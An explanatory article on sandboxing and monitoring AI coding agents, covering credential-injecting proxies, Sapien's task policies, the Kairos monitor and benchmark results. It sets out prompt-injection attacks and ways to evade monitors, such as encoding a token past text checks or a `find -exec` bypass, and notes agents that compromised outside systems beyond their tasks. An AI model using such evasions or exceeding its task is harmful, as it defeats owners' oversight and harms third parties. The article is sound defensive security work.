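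An agent that pushes code or calls a paid service needs a credential, and a program that can read the credential can copy it. Cloudflare considers putting a token in an environment variable the simplest option and the least secure. A program can instead exchange proof of its identity for a short-lived token, which limits how long a thief can use it, but many services don't support this. An egress proxy can keep the real credential out of the sandbox. The one in nono replaces a placeholder with the real token on requests to approved services. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt each request, and the sandbox's network rules have to force requests through it.

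Nono's proxy can fetch the real token from the operating system's keychain or a password manager, according to Help Net Security. Strands Box works similarly, but its gateway signs AWS requests on the agent's behalf, because those requests carry a signature instead of the secret. In Cloudflare's version, the proxy adds the credential to each request, so the program doesn't need a placeholder.

If a package script sends all the environment variables to an attacker, the attacker gets a placeholder that is useless elsewhere. But the script can also ask GitHub to delete the owner's repository. GitHub is an approved destination, so the proxy adds the real token to the request, and GitHub deletes the repository if the token allows it. The SSH agent has the same weakness.

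The proxy therefore has to restrict what a request may do as well as where it goes. For example, it could add the token only to requests that create an issue in one repository. Cloudflare notes that a proxy can do this even when the service offers no fine-grained permissions. Strands Box can also cap totals over a period, such as $100 a day for a payments service. These limits would still allow a $90 payment to the wrong person or a bug report that contains the `.env` file.

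### Sapien writes a policy for each task

A policy can tell a correct payment from a wrong one only if it describes the particular task. Sapien, from a team mostly at Google, has a language model write such a policy before the agent starts. That model sees only the user's request and the tool documentation, not the web pages, emails or files the agent will encounter, so instructions hidden in those can't influence the initial policy. Sapien then checks every tool call in the harness.

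A policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls in a notation based on regular expressions. For the request "fix issue 42 and comment on it", a policy might be:

```
read_issue(id=42) .
(read_file + edit_file(path=PREDICATE(in_src)) + run_tests)* .
post_comment(issue=42)
```

Dots separate successive steps, `+` means a choice, and `*` means any number of repetitions. The agent must read the issue first. It may then read files, edit files for which the function `in_src` returns true, and run the tests any number of times. It may post one comment, on issue 42, and the policy permits no actions after that.

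The policy can also save a tool's result and use it in a later check. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", it can require the agent to read the invoice list, then permit a payment only to Acme and only for an amount on that list. Sapien tracks the agent's position in the policy and the saved results. When it denies a call, it reports the failed condition to the agent so the agent can correct the call.

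Two further features handle tasks that such checks can't describe. A policy can ask a language model a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a particular document. Fooling this model doesn't permit other actions, because the fixed rules about tools and recipients still apply. A policy can also leave some rules to be written later. If the user says "do the tasks on my TODO list", the first policy permits only fetching the list, and Sapien then writes the remaining rules from the list's contents. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore get other actions permitted, as if the user had requested them.

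Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two collections of simulated office and software tasks. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and could fool every model that read untrusted text during the task. An attack counted as blocked only if the policy permitted no sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This test is demanding because the agent's own resistance to prompt injection doesn't count.

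| | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 97, mostly short | 108, with dozens of steps |
| Attacks | 949 | 212 |
| Attacks that Sapien blocked | 93.2 to 95.2 percent | 64.6 percent |
| Attacks that a list of permitted tools blocked | 82.7 to 86.8 percent | 32.4 percent |
| Tasks completed | 1 to 5 fewer than without a policy | Within 4 percent of the rate without a policy |
| Average time per task without a policy | 12 to 62 seconds | 548 seconds |
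| Average time per task with Sapien | 66 to 144 seconds | 679 seconds |

The ranges for AgentDojo cover four models. Because of the cost, only Gemini 3.8 Flash ran all of Toolathlon. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks, Sapien blocked between 62.5 percent of attacks (with Claude Sonnet 5) and 85 percent (with Claude Opus 5). Each model wrote its own policies, so the protection depends partly on the model, but 40 attacks are too few to rank the models reliably.

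Writing the policies took most of the extra time, while a fixed check took less than a millisecond. That extra time is hard to justify for a task that would otherwise take 20 seconds. On longer tasks, the policy also guided the agent. On the Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with and without Sapien, it took about 20 percent fewer steps with Sapien.

The lower rate on Toolathlon is more relevant to coding agents, because its attacks misuse tools that the task needs. In one attack, the agent has to summarise interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The correct and false summaries require the same call to write the same file. Tiffany and colleagues put 84 percent of the successful Toolathlon attacks in this category, where the harmful action differs from the correct one only in the meaning of some text.

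Sapien also needs tools with a narrow purpose. It can check a payment's recipient and amount, but it can't determine what an arbitrary Python program will do. In the Toolathlon tests, the team turned off the tool for running Python and required policies to restrict shell commands, for instance to `grep`. The policy for issue 42 permits the `run_tests` call, but Sapien can't monitor anything the packages do after that call starts.

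### Kairos waits before it decides

Kairos, by Hempel and colleagues, places its monitor around the whole agent instead of around the agent's tools. The agent runs in a microVM, and its network traffic and changes to the project must pass through the monitor on the host. A write by a package script reaches the monitor in the same form as a write by the agent's editing tool.

Some actions look harmless or harmful only in the light of later ones. Hempel and colleagues use the example of an agent that follows an online guide while setting up a repository, and the guide tells it to install a Git hook. Many projects use hooks, so a monitor that always refuses them will break legitimate setups. A monitor that allows this one may leave malicious code in the project. Kairos can postpone the decision. It handles each effect as follows:

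1. If one of the owner's rules forbids the effect, Kairos refuses it.
2. It checks the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient, a web address or a command. Each must match a value from a source that the owner trusts, which can include the task description.
3. It checks whether the effect contains data from a sensitive source, and whether the destination may receive that data.
4. If both checks succeed, Kairos releases the effect. Otherwise it defers the decision.

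Kairos applies a deferred file change to a separate copy that only the agent can see, much as MBOX and Sandlock do. It can hold a request that changes something on a server and give the agent a stand-in reply, but it has to decide whether to allow a request for information before sending it, because the agent needs the answer.

In the example, Kairos defers the hook and lets the agent continue. When the agent makes a commit, the hook runs inside the microVM and tries to send out a private key, but the policy blocks the attempt. A decision-maker, who may be a person or another language model, then examines the task and the recorded actions and discards the hook. The decision-maker can decide only on deferred effects, so an attacker who fools it can't get anything a fixed rule forbids.

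Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three sets of simulated tasks, using a language model as the decision-maker:

| Test and agent model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Kairos | Tasks completed when nobody attacked, without and with Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 629 attacks, GPT-4.1 | 47.0 and 2.7 percent | 82.7 and 85.1 percent |
| AgentDyn, 560 attacks on open-ended tasks, GPT-4o | 37.8 and 1.7 percent | 53.3 and 51.7 percent |
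| AutoDojo, 389 attacks that adapt to the defence, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4 and 8.8 percent | 66.7 and 65.3 percent |

Deferring decisions let the agent complete many more tasks. When Kairos instead refused everything it would usually defer, about as many AgentDojo attacks succeeded as before, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of the normal tasks. CaMeL, which fixes its program before the task begins, let only 0.2 percent of the AgentDojo attacks succeed but completed 38 percent of the normal tasks.

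Kairos performed less well under attack when the work was open-ended. On AgentDyn under attack, the agent completed 37.1 percent of the tasks with Kairos and 55.5 percent without it. Later steps often depended on an effect that Kairos was still holding, which added to the losses each time.

These percentages don't show whether Kairos or Sapien is better. The Kairos test counted successful attacks on a working agent, and fewer than half of the attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded even without a defence. The Sapien test assumed that the agent would always cooperate with the attacker.

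The test of Kairos also left out its most distinctive part. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so no microVM was involved, and an adapter passed each tool call to the monitor with its name and arguments. In real use, the monitor receives file operations and web requests, which reveal less about their purpose. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that none of the benchmarks contains an attack whose steps are each legitimate. The high success rate is therefore good evidence for Kairos's method of deciding, but weaker evidence of how well it would protect a laptop.

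In AgentDojo, Kairos used 17.7 percent more tokens (the units of text a language model processes) on normal tasks and 33.6 percent more during attacks. In separate tests, the microVM added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request. Hempel and colleagues consider these delays negligible beside the time a model takes to respond. They might matter for `npm install`, since 20,000 file operations would take an extra 38 seconds at that rate, though the test forced each file to disk, which npm may not do.

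Kairos would handle some of the earlier cases better than others. It can recognise the token from `.env` in an outgoing request if the owner has marked the file as sensitive. But it compares text, ignoring only spaces and capitalisation, so a script can evade it by encoding the token. Hempel and colleagues say they do not expect the authorisation checks to catch deliberate disguises. That may be reasonable for an agent that naively follows an injected instruction, but someone writing a hostile package can easily add an encoding step.

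Waiting wouldn't expose the altered Prettier either. The agent triggers the Git hook by making a commit during the session, which shows what the hook does. Prettier doesn't run until the owner next saves a file, and Kairos has to keep or discard the changes before then. The decision-maker would therefore have to recognise the malicious code by reading it.

Sapien and Kairos are both vulnerable when the user delegates authority to a document, for example by asking the agent to follow the instructions in a notice. An attacker who can edit the notice can add an instruction that the decision-maker treats as the user's. The adaptive attacks that still succeeded against Kairos exploited such tasks.

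Confinement doesn't depend on these judgements. In 2026, agents under test reached and compromised outside systems unrelated to their tasks. Hempel and colleagues argue that a monitor around the whole agent applies regardless of why the agent behaves as it does.

### Agents compared with operating systems

Deciding which actions to permit an agent to take resembles the problem that operating systems face with untrusted programs. Pirch and colleagues develop this comparison in detail. The table lists five of the pairs they compare and an important difference in each.

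| Part of an agent | Counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model | User | Text in a web page can change what the model tries to do |
| Harness | Kernel | The harness is usually an ordinary program under the owner's account |
| Tool | System call | A single tool, such as a shell, can run any program |
| Skill | Program | A skill describes a goal, and the model chooses the steps |
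| Context | Memory | Trusted and untrusted text have no barrier between them |

Pirch and colleagues used the comparison to examine four assistants: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They chose these four to represent different designs, including one that puts security first and one that wraps an existing agent in a protected environment. Several of the protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. More than 100 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, five of them critical, had been published since its release in November 2025.

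All four assistants enforced their file rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes untrusted input, which violates privilege separation. The well-tried remedy in operating systems is to put the check in a separate process or in the kernel. Pirch and colleagues conclude that such established techniques could fix many of the vulnerabilities they found.

All four also put trusted and untrusted text into the same context. Page tables keep one process out of another's memory, and a harness could similarly isolate documents by giving each to a separate model. But an agent usually has to combine what it reads with what the user wants, and once both are in one context, no similar mechanism stops a document from influencing the agent's next action.

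Sysfilter can list a program's possible system calls in advance, but a skill has no fixed list of actions, because the tool calls it leads to depend on the model, the task and the surrounding text. A harness can limit which tools are available while the model follows a skill, but it can't work out the right limits from the skill's text alone.

### More code to trust

Controls that take account of an agent's task need much more code than a Landlock rule, and a bug in that code can let the agent bypass them. Strands Box contains two interpreters, a broker and a network gateway. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote about its design, acknowledges that the extra code creates more opportunity for such bugs. To reduce the risk, AWS wrote Strands Box in Rust and tested it with malformed input. A proxy that inserts credentials also becomes a valuable target, because it holds the real secrets and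 reads the decrypted traffic.

Some of these controls repeat the mistakes that Garfinkel described in early interposition tools. For example, a policy that permits any shell command starting with `find`, a program for locating files, also permits `find . -exec sh install.sh \;`, which runs a script. Whoever writes the check has to know every option of every permitted program and every feature of the shell, just as Janus had to reproduce the kernel's handling of paths. Strands Box reduces this problem by running shell commands in its own interpreter, so the component that checks an action also performs it, as Ostia's supervisor did. However, AWS then has to make that interpreter behave like the shells that existing scripts expect.

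The policies can contain mistakes too. Brooker concedes that people may find Dogwood's rules hard to read and write, and suggests that coding agents write them. Sapien's policies also come from a model, and some were looser than necessary. A few let the agent write anywhere in a directory instead of only to the exact file, so an attacker could alter other files there. An owner who can't read the rules is unlikely to notice such a gap.

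These controls also work only if a program can't avoid them. Tiffany and colleagues assume that nothing can bypass Sapien's checks, but a harness can't guarantee that once it has started a package script as an ordinary process. Kairos relies on the microVM to prevent bypasses, and Brooker says Strands Box includes the operating system's sandbox to make the policy layer "the only way out of the box". If a script run by `npm install` could connect directly to the internet, it could skip the gateway, and neither the event history nor the request limits would apply to it.
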